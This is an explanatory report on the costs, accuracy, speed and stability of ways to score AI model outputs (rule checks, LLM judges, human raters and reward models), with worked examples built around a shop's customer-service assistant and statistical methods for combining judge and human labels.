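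A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or chooses an answer. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built one from about 6,000 preference pairs. For the first 3,000, a large teacher model compared the two replies, quoted the passages that made one better, and condensed the differences into a short rubric. The teacher then judged the pair again with the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the recorded preference. They trained a smaller model on these rubrics so that it could write new ones. For the other 3,000 pairs, the smaller model wrote the rubrics and the teacher wrote justifications and verdicts, which the researchers used to train a separate judge.

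The larger version of this system averaged 88.3 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 81.4 per cent for the best conventional reward model in the study. But the comparison left out Skywork-Reward-V2, which returns only a number. One of the three benchmarks, RM-Bench, tests whether scorers detect subtle errors and are unaffected by differences in style. The generative system scored 87.6 per cent on it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists higher RM-Bench scores for Skywork, with 92.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 96.0 per cent for a version trained on a set of 40 million pairs.

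Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the two trained generative models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 70.1 and 71.0, while the conventional Skywork model scored 84.1. But on a test of ranking replies by whether they follow instructions, Skywork's rankings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the correct ones, while Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.41 as an ordinary judge and 0.52 with the Skill-RM procedure. Written reasoning seems most useful when a reply has to meet several explicit requirements, because the model can check them one at a time.

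The three kinds of reward model also differ in how directly they carry human preferences:

| Reward model | Source of the choices | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human pairs | Raters or users | One step: the model generalises from people's choices |
| Trained on AI-labelled pairs | An LLM judge | Two steps: human preferences helped to shape the judge, whose verdicts then shaped the reward model |
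| Generative, as in *CDRRM* | Recorded preferences and a teacher model | Mixed: recorded preferences filtered the first rubrics, but the teacher wrote them and supplied the final judge's training verdicts |

How far the generative model is from human judgement also depends on who labelled the original pairs. If an LLM judge labelled them, the filter checks one model's rubric against another model's preference, and perhaps no person ever compared any of the replies.

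## What does one label cost?

The price of a single rating is only part of what a label costs. A developer also has to pay for setting up, may need several ratings for each label, and usually throws some labels away. One formula covers all four signals:

total = F + (N × p × k) / u

F is the fixed cost, N is the number of usable labels the developer needs, p is the price of one rating, k is the number of ratings per label, and u is the share of labels that are usable.

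Suppose the shop wants human verdicts on 1,000 of its assistant's replies. It spends $10,000 on guidelines, recruitment and calibration, pays $1 a rating, has three people rate each reply, and discards one label in five. The total is

10,000 + (1,000 × 1 × 3) / 0.8 = $13,750

or $13.75 per label. For 100,000 labels the same calculation gives $385,000, which is only $3.85 each, because more labels share the fixed cost.

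### Fixed costs

Nearly all the cost of a rule check is fixed. Someone has to specify the correct result, write the test and audit it. The audit alone can be a lot of work; for SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers judge each of 286 suspect tasks. An end-state check also needs a copy of the software for the assistant to work in. A simulated website often costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. That comes to several million dollars, but developers can reuse the sites for later models. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. Only part of that sum would go to scoring, because the environments also include tasks and software.

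Running a rule check costs very little. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.05 an hour for a container, an isolated space for running code, with a minimum of five minutes. A five-minute test run costs about $0.0042. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the same run costs between $0.0075 and $0.48, depending on how much memory the tests need. Producing the output to be scored is often far more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by AI agents, or $1.84 per attempt. The formula leaves out this cost because developers pay it whichever signal they use.

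An LLM judge needs a rubric and a set of human labels to test it against. Those labels can be expensive in specialist fields. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, if each label takes five minutes, one label costs $41.67 and the labels for a 50-text test cost $2,083.

Their method reduces the number of human labels needed for such a test. It draws 20 random sets of texts and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other language models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. Experts then label only that set. In the medical example, 25 labels chosen this way estimated the judge's reliability as accurately as 50 chosen at random, which saved $1,042. Across all their tests, the method reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 32.5 per cent. But it beat random selection in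 only 53.8 per cent of individual trials, so a developer who uses it once may well gain nothing.

Most of the fixed cost of a reward model is preference data. Hugging Face assumes that an H100 graphics processor costs $2.50 an hour. At that rate, 200 hours of training and trial runs cost $500, while 50,000 preference pairs at $1 each cost $50,000, including any the developer later discards.

### Six cents against 67 cents

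A much-cited comparison of AI and human label prices comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, who used prices from 2023. The task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word. The prompt was 830 tokens long on average and the model's written reasoning 61 tokens. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, and the researchers counted two calls per pair so that each summary could come first once:

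2 × (830 × 0.03 + 61 × 0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

They rounded this to $0.06. For the human price, they took Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. The post and the two summaries had 304 words in total:

304 / 50 × 0.11 = $0.67

Lee and colleagues concluded that AI labels were over ten times cheaper than human labels. They acknowledged leaving out the cost of training annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowd workers, and the cost of setting up the AI labelling. The estimate also assumes one human rating per pair and no discarded labels. The AI price is for GPT-4, but the labels in their experiments came from Google's PaLM 2.

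The price of an AI label has fallen a lot since then. In November 2026, the same two calls cost about $0.018 with Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and about $0.0002 with Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current one. OpenAI charged the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra as Anthropic did for Fable, and matched Haiku's price with GPT-6 Luna. Lambert puts an AI label in 2026 at less than $0.01, but his example is GPT-4o, and a label from the strongest current models can easily cost more.

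Human labels have not become cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. Advertised pay helps explain why the range is so wide. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical rates for work in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October. These rates cover writing and teaching as well as rating.

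The developer pays more for a label than the rater receives. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. Its customers therefore pay roughly 1.5 times the experts' wages. With that markup, a two-minute rating by someone on $24 an hour would cost $1.20, and a five-minute rating by a lawyer on $400 an hour would cost $50. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, three experts graded each attempt, and one comparison took an expert more than an hour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour and the same markup, the three ratings would cost over $450.

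### Contracts for human data

Developers usually buy human preference data from a specialist company, under a contract for a whole dataset. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $10 per preference, that would buy about 50,000 preferences.

The developer will lose some of these preferences to calibration. If the six batches are equal in size, and the developer discards half of the first two and a tenth of the other four, 77 per cent of the preferences are usable. The price of a usable preference then rises from $10 to about $13.

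Bad timing can waste much more. Suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer whose model is late can't always postpone the labelling. The raters may then have to compare replies from a model that the developer no longer intends to improve. Lambert adds that data that doesn't fit directly into an existing training process often goes stale, and that teams new to human preferences may see no improvement by the last weeks of the contract. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. In the formula, u can therefore fall to zero even when every rater has worked carefully.

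According to Lambert, suppliers put big-budget and famous customers ahead of small buyers, and some have delivered what they promised only after a threat of legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data. Because of the cost and effort, many new teams use AI labels or existing reward models instead.

### When judging is expensive

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. One attempt at one paper cost about $400 with the model o1. Grading that attempt cost $66 with the smaller o3-mini as judge but, according to Hugging Face, would have cost about $830 with o1, roughly twice the cost of the attempt itself.

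The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Grading works out at $0.16 per criterion with o3-mini and $2.00 with o1, so an o1 label cost more than the cheapest human preferences do today, but less than an expert's label. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that grading one paper takes a person dozens of hours and costs thousands of dollars.

The judge was expensive because it had to read so much. It graded each criterion in a separate call, and each call contained the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files from the attempt. For one paper, this added up to about 50 million tokens of input and 2 million of output. The same tokens would cost $6 today at Haiku 5.5's basic price, but the price per token is five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens. These prompts averaged about 120,000 tokens, so the total would be $30 if all of them were over the limit.

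The same problem affects any judge that has to read an agent's full transcript. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* cites an Epoch AI estimate that these transcripts grow about fivefold each year, and predicts that they will soon reach half a million tokens per task. Mechanize has an interest in this forecast because it sells training tasks and uses the growth to argue for expensive ones. The table below shows how longer transcripts affect the price of a label. It assumes that a short label needs 2,000 tokens of input (the shop's rubric, its refund policy and one conversation) and that every label needs 200 tokens of output.

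| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Short label | Label on a 500,000-token transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, or $0.50 for long prompts | $0.0003 | $0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.006 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.012 | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.024 | $4.01 |

A separate call for each of 20 criteria would raise Fable's price for the long transcript to about $80. Developers can avoid most of this cost with caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later call reuses it. The first call would store the transcript for $5.00, and the other 19 could read it for $0.10 each, for a total input cost of $6.90.

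Checking an agent during its work costs more than checking it once at the end. If the agent takes 100 steps of 5,000 tokens each, a judge that rereads the whole record after every step reads about 25 million tokens, compared with 500,000 for a single check at the end. With Fable as the judge and no caching, the 25 million input tokens would cost about $202.

### From a thousand labels to ten million

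The next table applies the formula to short conversations with the shop's assistant, at November 2026 prices. It rests on the following assumptions:

- Staff time costs $100 an hour.
- The rule check needs a $20,000 simulated shop and 50 hours of work to write and audit the tests. Each check uses a container for five minutes.
- Each judge needs 50 hours of staff time, half of it to label 500 replies for a test. It scores every reply three times, because the first three runs gave Lail and Markham most of the benefit of repetition.
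- Human raters cost $10,000 to recruit and train and $1 per rating. Three people rate each reply, and 80 per cent of the labels are usable.
- The reward model learns from 50,000 usable human preference pairs, bought on the same terms, and costs $500 to train. An H100 then scores 25,000 replies an hour.

| Signal | Fixed cost | Each further label | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 10 million labels |
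|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | $25,000 | $0.0042 | $25,004 | $25,420 | $67,000 |
| Judge, Haiku 5.5 | $5,000 | $0.0009 | $5,001 | $5,090 | $14,000 |
| Judge, Fable 5.2 | $5,000 | $0.072 | $5,072 | $12,200 | $725,000 |
| Human raters | $10,000 | $3.75 | $13,750 | $385,000 | $37.5 million |
| Reward model | $198,000 | $0.0001 | $198,000 | $198,010 | $199,000 |

At 1,000 labels, human raters cost less than three times as much as either judge, and the choice of judge model makes almost no difference to the total cost. A developer that needs only 500 labels has no reason to build a judge, since its staff would have to label 500 replies to test it. At 10 million labels, almost no developer can afford human raters, and Fable costs about 50 times as much as Haiku.

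The rule check's cost ranking depends heavily on the simulated shop. If the rule only had to compare an answer with a number, a programmer might write it in an afternoon, and it would then be the cheapest signal at every scale. But a developer who also wants to know whether the explanation was considerate has to pay for a second signal.

Caching and batch processing can make the judge much cheaper. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same rubric and policy each time, caching lowers Fable's price per rating from $0.024 to about $0.012. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch processing, and combining the two discounts would lower the price of ten million labels from $725,000 to about $190,000. But a judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict would cost $0.096 per rating without the discounts, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

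### When is a reward model cheaper than a judge?

A reward model has a high fixed cost and a tiny price per label, so it becomes cheaper than a judge once it has scored enough replies. The break-even number is

N = (F<sub>reward model</sub> − F<sub>judge</sub>) / (c<sub>judge</sub> − c<sub>reward model</sub>)

where c is the cost of each further label. For Fable 5.2 at its standard price, this gives

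(198,000 − 5,000) / (0.072 − 0.0001) ≈ 2.7 million labels

With a cheap judge the number is much higher, and it changes quickly. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, by roughly 80 per cent (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). By November its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost about half the reduced price.

| Judge | Cost of three ratings | Break-even |
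|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, standard price | $0.072 | 2.7 million labels |
| Fable 5.2, with caching and batch processing | $0.018 | 10.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the July cut | about $0.0096 | 20 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.0019 | 106 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, November | $0.0009 | 241 million |

The break-even against OpenAI's cheapest model rose twelvefold in about four months, although reward models had not become more expensive. A developer who builds a reward model to save money therefore risks the next price cut making an LLM judge cheaper. The calculation also assumes that each judge is good enough for the task, which is less likely for cheap judges.

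Most of the reward model's cost is human labour, which AI labels can replace. If Fable labels the 50,000 training pairs at $0.072 each, the total fixed cost falls from $198,000 to about $9,100, including the test of the judge. The reward model then becomes cheaper than Fable after 57,000 labels. However, it also learns any bias Fable has.

Keeping a reward model up to date adds to its fixed cost. If the shop's assistant changes and the developer buys 10,000 new human-labeled pairs, the data and training cost about $38,000. The updated model has to score another 530,000 replies before it recovers that cost relative to using Fable as the judge at the standard price. If the assistant changes again before the model has scored that many, the judge would have been cheaper.

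### The cost of a correct label

A cheap label is poor value if it is wrong too often. Dividing the price by the share of labels that are correct adjusts for this. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the AI labeller agreed with the human preference on 78.0 per cent of the summary pairs. Dividing $0.057 by 0.78 gives $0.073 per correct label, still far below $0.67.

However, this calculation makes inaccurate labels look better than they are. A coin toss is free and picks the preferred summary half the time, so its cost per correct label is zero. The calculation ignores the harm done by the wrong labels, and the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong.

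One way to count that cost is to ask how many extra labels make up for the errors. Suppose the shop wants to know how often people prefer its new assistant to the old one. If each label is correct with probability a, and the errors are random and equally likely in both directions, the shop needs roughly

1 / (2a − 1)²

times as many labels for an equally precise estimate. At 78 per cent accuracy the factor is 3.2, which raises the effective price of Lee and colleagues' AI label to $0.18. At 60 per cent it is 25, and the price becomes $1.43, more than twice that of a human label. The order reverses at an accuracy of about 65 per cent, if the human labels are always correct. Real human labels contain errors as well, so the AI's accuracy could fall somewhat lower before they became the better buy.

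Collecting more labels doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as an LLM judge scoring flattering answers too highly. Where such a bias could decide the result, a few hundred careful human labels are a better buy than ten million labels from the judge, regardless of price.

Greater accuracy can also be expensive. The Decoder reports that, as judges on PaperBench, o3-mini was 83 per cent accurate and o1 was 84 per cent accurate. One percentage point is about four criteria per paper, and o1 cost $764 more per paper, so each additional correct label cost roughly $184. An expert who charged $500 an hour and spent 15 minutes on a criterion would cost $125. If the developer could tell which criteria o3-mini was likely to get wrong, sending those to the expert would be cheaper than paying for o1.

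A more expensive judge is often worth its price when the developer is looking for something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are dismissive, and a human panel checks every reply the judge flags, at $3.75 per reply. The accuracy figures below are invented, but the judges' prices are those of a single rating from Haiku and Fable.

| | Cheap judge | Expensive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 10,000 ratings | $3 | $240 |
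| Dismissive replies flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 495 (5%) | 99 (1%) |
| Cost of human checks | $2,081 | $671 |
| Total per dismissive reply found | $34.74 | $11.39 |

The expensive judge costs 80 times as much per rating as the cheaper one, but finding each dismissive reply with it costs a third as much, because it sends far fewer acceptable replies to the human panel.

Sometimes a person or program acts on the label directly. The expected cost is then

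c + e × L

where c is the price of the label, e is the probability that it is wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong decision. Imagine that the shop has to decide whether a customer damaged a tablet before returning it, which no rule can settle. A judge charges $0.0009 and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, while a human panel charges $3.75 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The panel is the cheaper choice whenever a mistake costs more than about $37. If a wrong decision costs the shop the full $989.70, the judge's label has an expected cost of $148 and the panel's $53.

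## Which scores can be produced for live traffic?

A signal that works on a thousand test replies may not work on the replies that the shop's assistant sends to real customers. Scoring live traffic requires high throughput, short delay, broad coverage and stability, and none of the four signals has them all. Throughput is the number of labels a signal can produce in a given time, and delay is the time one label takes. Coverage is the range of requests the signal can score, including unforeseen requests with no reference answer. Stability means that the same reply would get the same score next month.

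| Signal | Throughput | Delay | Coverage | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Very high for simple checks | Usually far below a second, but minutes for some test suites | Only conditions that someone can state in advance | Fixed until someone edits the rule |
| LLM judge | High, at a price | From 0.15 seconds to several seconds | Almost any reply, though not always accurately | Shifts when the model or prompt changes |
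| Human rater | Low | Minutes to weeks | Any request, but only in a sample | Can shift with new raters or guidelines |
| Reward model | Very high | Often below a quarter of a second | Any reply, including ones unlike its training data | Gives the same scores, but goes out of date |

### Throughput and delay

Developers can raise throughput by running many copies of a scorer, but this doesn't shorten the wait for each score. The wait matters most when the score has to arrive before the customer sees the reply, for example because the shop blocks replies that fail. A daily quality report can use a much slower scorer.

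The times below come from three sources. *Think Twice* (2025) measured reward models on two H100 processors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) timed 13 commercially hosted judges over the internet. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency. The agency could not send its data to an outside judge, so it ran a very large open model on an ordinary processor.

| Scorer | Time per item |
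|---|---|
| Reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.015 seconds |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 0.25 seconds |
| Reward models that reason in writing | 5.1 to 15.9 seconds |
| JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities | 0.15 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 1.89 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 3.14 seconds |
| Judge with 744 billion parameters on an ordinary processor | About 9 minutes |

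The times for the three hosted judges are medians, and some calls take much longer. One in 20 GPT-6 calls took at least 3.86 seconds. The judges returned only a verdict and probabilities, so a judge that also explains its decision would be slower.

If the shop's assistant sends 100,000 replies a day, GPT-6 could score them all at 1.89 seconds each with an average of just over two calls running at a time. A conventional reward model would need about half an hour at 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples, the rate *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists for one system. A person who spends two minutes on each reply can score 240 in an eight-hour day, so the shop would need 417 raters to rate every reply once.

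PayPal wanted to sort about 148,000 records of coding sessions before using them to train a model. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Our Own Jev* that a leading LLM judge took 1.77 seconds per session, or about 73 hours for all of them. They trained a smaller judge to choose between fixed answers without writing any text. It took 0.176 seconds per session, so one processor could finish in about seven hours. On 200 test sessions, the smaller judge agreed with a leading model 85 per cent of the time on whether a session involved coding, but only 68 per cent of the time when it had to choose between eight types of work.

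### Requests without a reference answer

The earlier rule check for the tablet can't run on live traffic, because nobody writes down the correct final state of the database before a customer asks for a refund. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth among the weaknesses of monitoring a system in use.

A rule can still check conditions that apply to every request. In Anthropic's refund example, one such condition is a $100 limit on any refund the assistant processes. The shop could also check that no refund goes to a card the customer didn't pay with, and that every promised refund has a matching database entry. Such rules catch forbidden actions, but they don't show whether a permitted refund was the right one.

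Another option is to check for something that usually accompanies the right answer. PayPal's simplest rule counted a session as coding if the assistant had touched a file or used an editing tool. In the test by Weng and colleagues, the rule correctly excluded 94 per cent of non-coding sessions but found only 53 per cent of coding sessions.

An LLM judge can score almost any reply, but it may have no basis for its score. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 answers to general questions. People had labelled half of the answers as containing invented information. Without a reference text, the judges agreed with 53.5 to 56.0 per cent of the labels, barely better than guessing, though their average confidence was between 91 and 96 per cent. Agreement was about 69 per cent on another set, where the judges could compare summaries with the original documents. The sets differ in other ways, so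 the documents may not explain the whole gap, but the result is another reason to give the shop's judge the refund policy and the customer's order record. Anthropic also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information.

The rubric also limits coverage. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 simulated conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Many of the problems they found in the assistant spanned several messages, as when a customer said "confirm my order" after the assistant had lost track of which order it had proposed.

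The judge had flagged many such problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so the judge scored 113 of the 114 notes about confirmations or the shopping basket under tone of voice. These scores didn't affect the gate, because its developers had designed it to fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule, so a better judge model would not have changed the gate's result. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories to the rubric and connecting them to the gate, but they haven't tested this.

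A reward model's scores are least reliable for requests unlike its training data. People are best at recognising failures that no rubric mentions, but they can read only a small share of the traffic. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of conversations every week.

### When the judge changes

A rule or a frozen reward model changes only when the developer changes it, but an outside company may update the model behind an LLM judge without changing the model's name.

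The size and direction of the shift are hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of several judges on the same student essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria, while the previous update in the same family had raised them. A newer judge also isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust improvement between successive MiniMax models.

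If every score falls by the same amount, the developer can add that amount back. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), one update to a Mistral model made it give the same score to 93 per cent of the proposals it judged. Adjusting those scores cannot restore the lost differences between proposals.

Stored labels also go out of date. When Weng and colleagues had two leading judges relabel 500 sessions, the judges agreed on 376, but their shared answer matched the stored label on only 101 of those. The models, prompts and categories had all changed over time, so it isn't clear how much of the mismatch came from the models.

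A change in the judge looks the same as a change in the assistant, so the shop might withdraw a good update if the average score drops. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of anchors, which are replies that people have already labelled, and having the current judge rescore an anchor at regular intervals. The anchors and their human labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels widens or narrows, the judge must have changed.

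Li tested this in simulations built from two collections of human ratings. With 200 anchors, one scored after every five live items, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chat replies and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li made the judge much harsher, the method usually detected the change too late with the smaller set of anchors, and in 48 of 60 runs on chat replies it wrongly attributed the change to the assistant.

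Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on chat replies where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for random variation to look significant. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a test that corrects for repeated checking.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

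A judge that covers all the traffic and people who read a small sample can produce a better estimate together than either can alone. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all replies + average of (human − judge) on the replies that both scored

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 of the assistant's replies and passes 86 per cent. People then score a random 300 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts. On those 300, the judge passes 84 per cent and the people pass 78 per cent, so the judge is 6 points too generous. The corrected rate is

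0.86 + (0.78 − 0.84) = 0.80, or 80 per cent

Human raters passed 78 per cent of the sample. The judge passed 84 per cent of the sample and 86 per cent of all replies, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the traffic as a whole. The corrected rate takes this into account. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, even if the judge is biased.

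Its precision depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10 per cent of the sample, or 30 replies. The judge must have passed 24 that the people failed, and failed 6 that the people passed, which gives the net difference of 18 replies, or 6 per cent. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(0.86 × 0.14) / 10,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²) / 300 = 0.000012 + 0.000321 = 0.000333

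The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. The square root of the total is 0.018, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would have a margin of 4.7 points:

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 300) = 0.047

The shop would need about 515 human labels to get a margin of 3.6 points without the judge, 215 more than it used. Even ten million judge labels would only reduce the margin to 3.5 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 replies that people scored.

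A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and the people disagreed on 20 per cent of the sample, with the same net difference of 6 points, the margin would be 5.1 points, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge. In this example, the judge helps only if disagreement stays below about 17 per cent. More advanced versions of the method avoid this problem by giving less weight to a judge that predicts people's judgements badly.

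The same idea works for more complicated measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied it to the quality of ranked results, which is measured for a whole query even though people label single documents. The paper also checked the method against a live comparison of two versions of a product.

### When the correction fails

The replies that people rate have to be a random sample. If the 300 replies came from customers who had complained, the judge's errors would probably be larger than usual. If the judge's pass rate on those replies were 20 points too high, the formula would give an overall pass rate of 66 per cent, although the true rate might be 80.

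The correction also works only if the judge stays the same. Suppose an update makes the judge 5 points more generous, so it passes 91 per cent of the same replies. If the shop still subtracts the old correction of 6 points, it will report 85 per cent and conclude that the assistant has improved. The shop needs a new correction for the updated judge, which it can calculate without new human labels by having that judge score the same 300 replies.

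Rare failures are harder to find in a sample. If 0.5 per cent of replies promise a refund that the shop can't give, a random sample of 300 will contain 1.5 of them on average, and has a 22 per cent chance of containing none. If human raters find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 of the 10,000 replies.

The judge can't fill the gap if it doesn't flag such failures. An older formula estimates the true failure rate from the judge's reported rate and its known error rates:

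true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula fails for their coffee assistant. The gate reported a rate of zero, so the formula gives zero or less, although people had confirmed 23 defects that only independent human labels could reveal.

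A shop that checks its live-traffic estimate every day and stops collecting labels once the result looks good can't rely on ordinary margins of error, which assume the sample size was fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid no matter when the shop stops.

### How many human reviews are needed?

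In the work that includes the kappas for empathic communication, Kim also turns the calculation around, starting from the precision a developer wants. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give this precision without a judge, and N the number of replies that the judge scores. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. Solving Kim's equation for n, the number of human reviews needed, gives

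n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

If n* is 200, R² is 0.70 and the judge scores 2,000 replies, the shop needs 65 human reviews. As the judge scores more replies, that number falls towards a minimum of n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² were only 0.1, the shop would need at least 180 of the 200 human reviews, however many replies the judge scored. In the earlier example of 300 reviews, R² is about 0.48, so judge labels could replace at most about half of the human ones.

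Judges predict human ratings better for some qualities than for others. Under Kim's allocation rule, people review a larger share of the replies whose human ratings the judge predicts poorly. If human ratings vary equally in each group of replies, the variance formula implies that the share reviewed in each group should be proportional to √(1 − R²).

Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and the same target of 200. The design that needs the fewest reviews covers 6.5 per cent of the first group and 12.1 per cent of the second, which is 33 and 61 items, or 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so the rule saves only 7 per cent. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9 per cent, when the judge is very good on one group and almost useless on the other. When R² is 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2 per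 cent. A badly chosen split can require many more reviews. Reviewing 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second takes 195 reviews to reach the same precision as the 94.

The shop has to estimate R² from a small trial, and it will order too few reviews if the estimate is too high. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats human ratings as correct, which is doubtful for qualities on which raters often disagree.

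### Random samples or uncertain cases?

The shop could send people only the replies on which the judge is unsure, instead of a random sample. This may find mistakes efficiently, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong about the other replies. For example, the judge might be wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 replies, with 500 of those mistakes among the 1,000 replies on which it is least confident and 500 among the other 9,000. People review the 1,000 uncertain replies and correct every mistake. If the ratio of wrong passes to wrong fails is the same in both groups, the pass rate falls from 86 to 83 per cent. The true rate is 80 per cent, but the shop can't detect the remaining error from the 1,000 human labels.

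The shop can fix this by also reviewing some of the confident verdicts and giving them more weight. If people review one confident verdict in every hundred, each reviewed verdict counts for a hundred replies. The result is noisy, because a single mistake among the reviewed verdicts moves the estimate for 10,000 replies by one percentage point.

With a budget of 1,300 human reviews, the choice looks like this:

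| Replies that people review | Wrong verdicts corrected | Margin of error for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 at random | About 130 | 1.8 points |
| The 1,000 least certain, plus 300 at random from the rest | About 517 | 2.5 points |

Random sampling gives the better estimate, but reviewing uncertain cases corrects four times as many individual verdicts. A shop that mainly wants to know whether its assistant is improving should sample at random. If a wrong verdict could cost a customer money, the shop should have people review the uncertain cases and a smaller random sample of the rest.

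Experiments support choosing items to label at random when the goal is an estimate. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) compared purely random choice with an existing method that gave equal weight to random choice and the model's uncertainty. On a post-election survey and three other datasets, random choice gave margins of error that were about as narrow, and often slightly narrower. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only methods that ignore the item at hand, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from a very good measure of uncertainty. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation, where the best mixture typically gave only a quarter of the weight to uncertainty.

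Routing uncertain cases to a second scorer often works well for individual verdicts, and that scorer can be a stronger judge instead of a person. In the study of JEV by Li and colleagues, a fast judge's verdict stood if its confidence was high enough, and GPT-6 decided the other cases. On 1,610 pairs of answers, GPT-6 judged 31 per cent, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. In a live test on 510 of these pairs, the median delay was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6. On two harder sets, the system had to send 74 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6 to match its accuracy.

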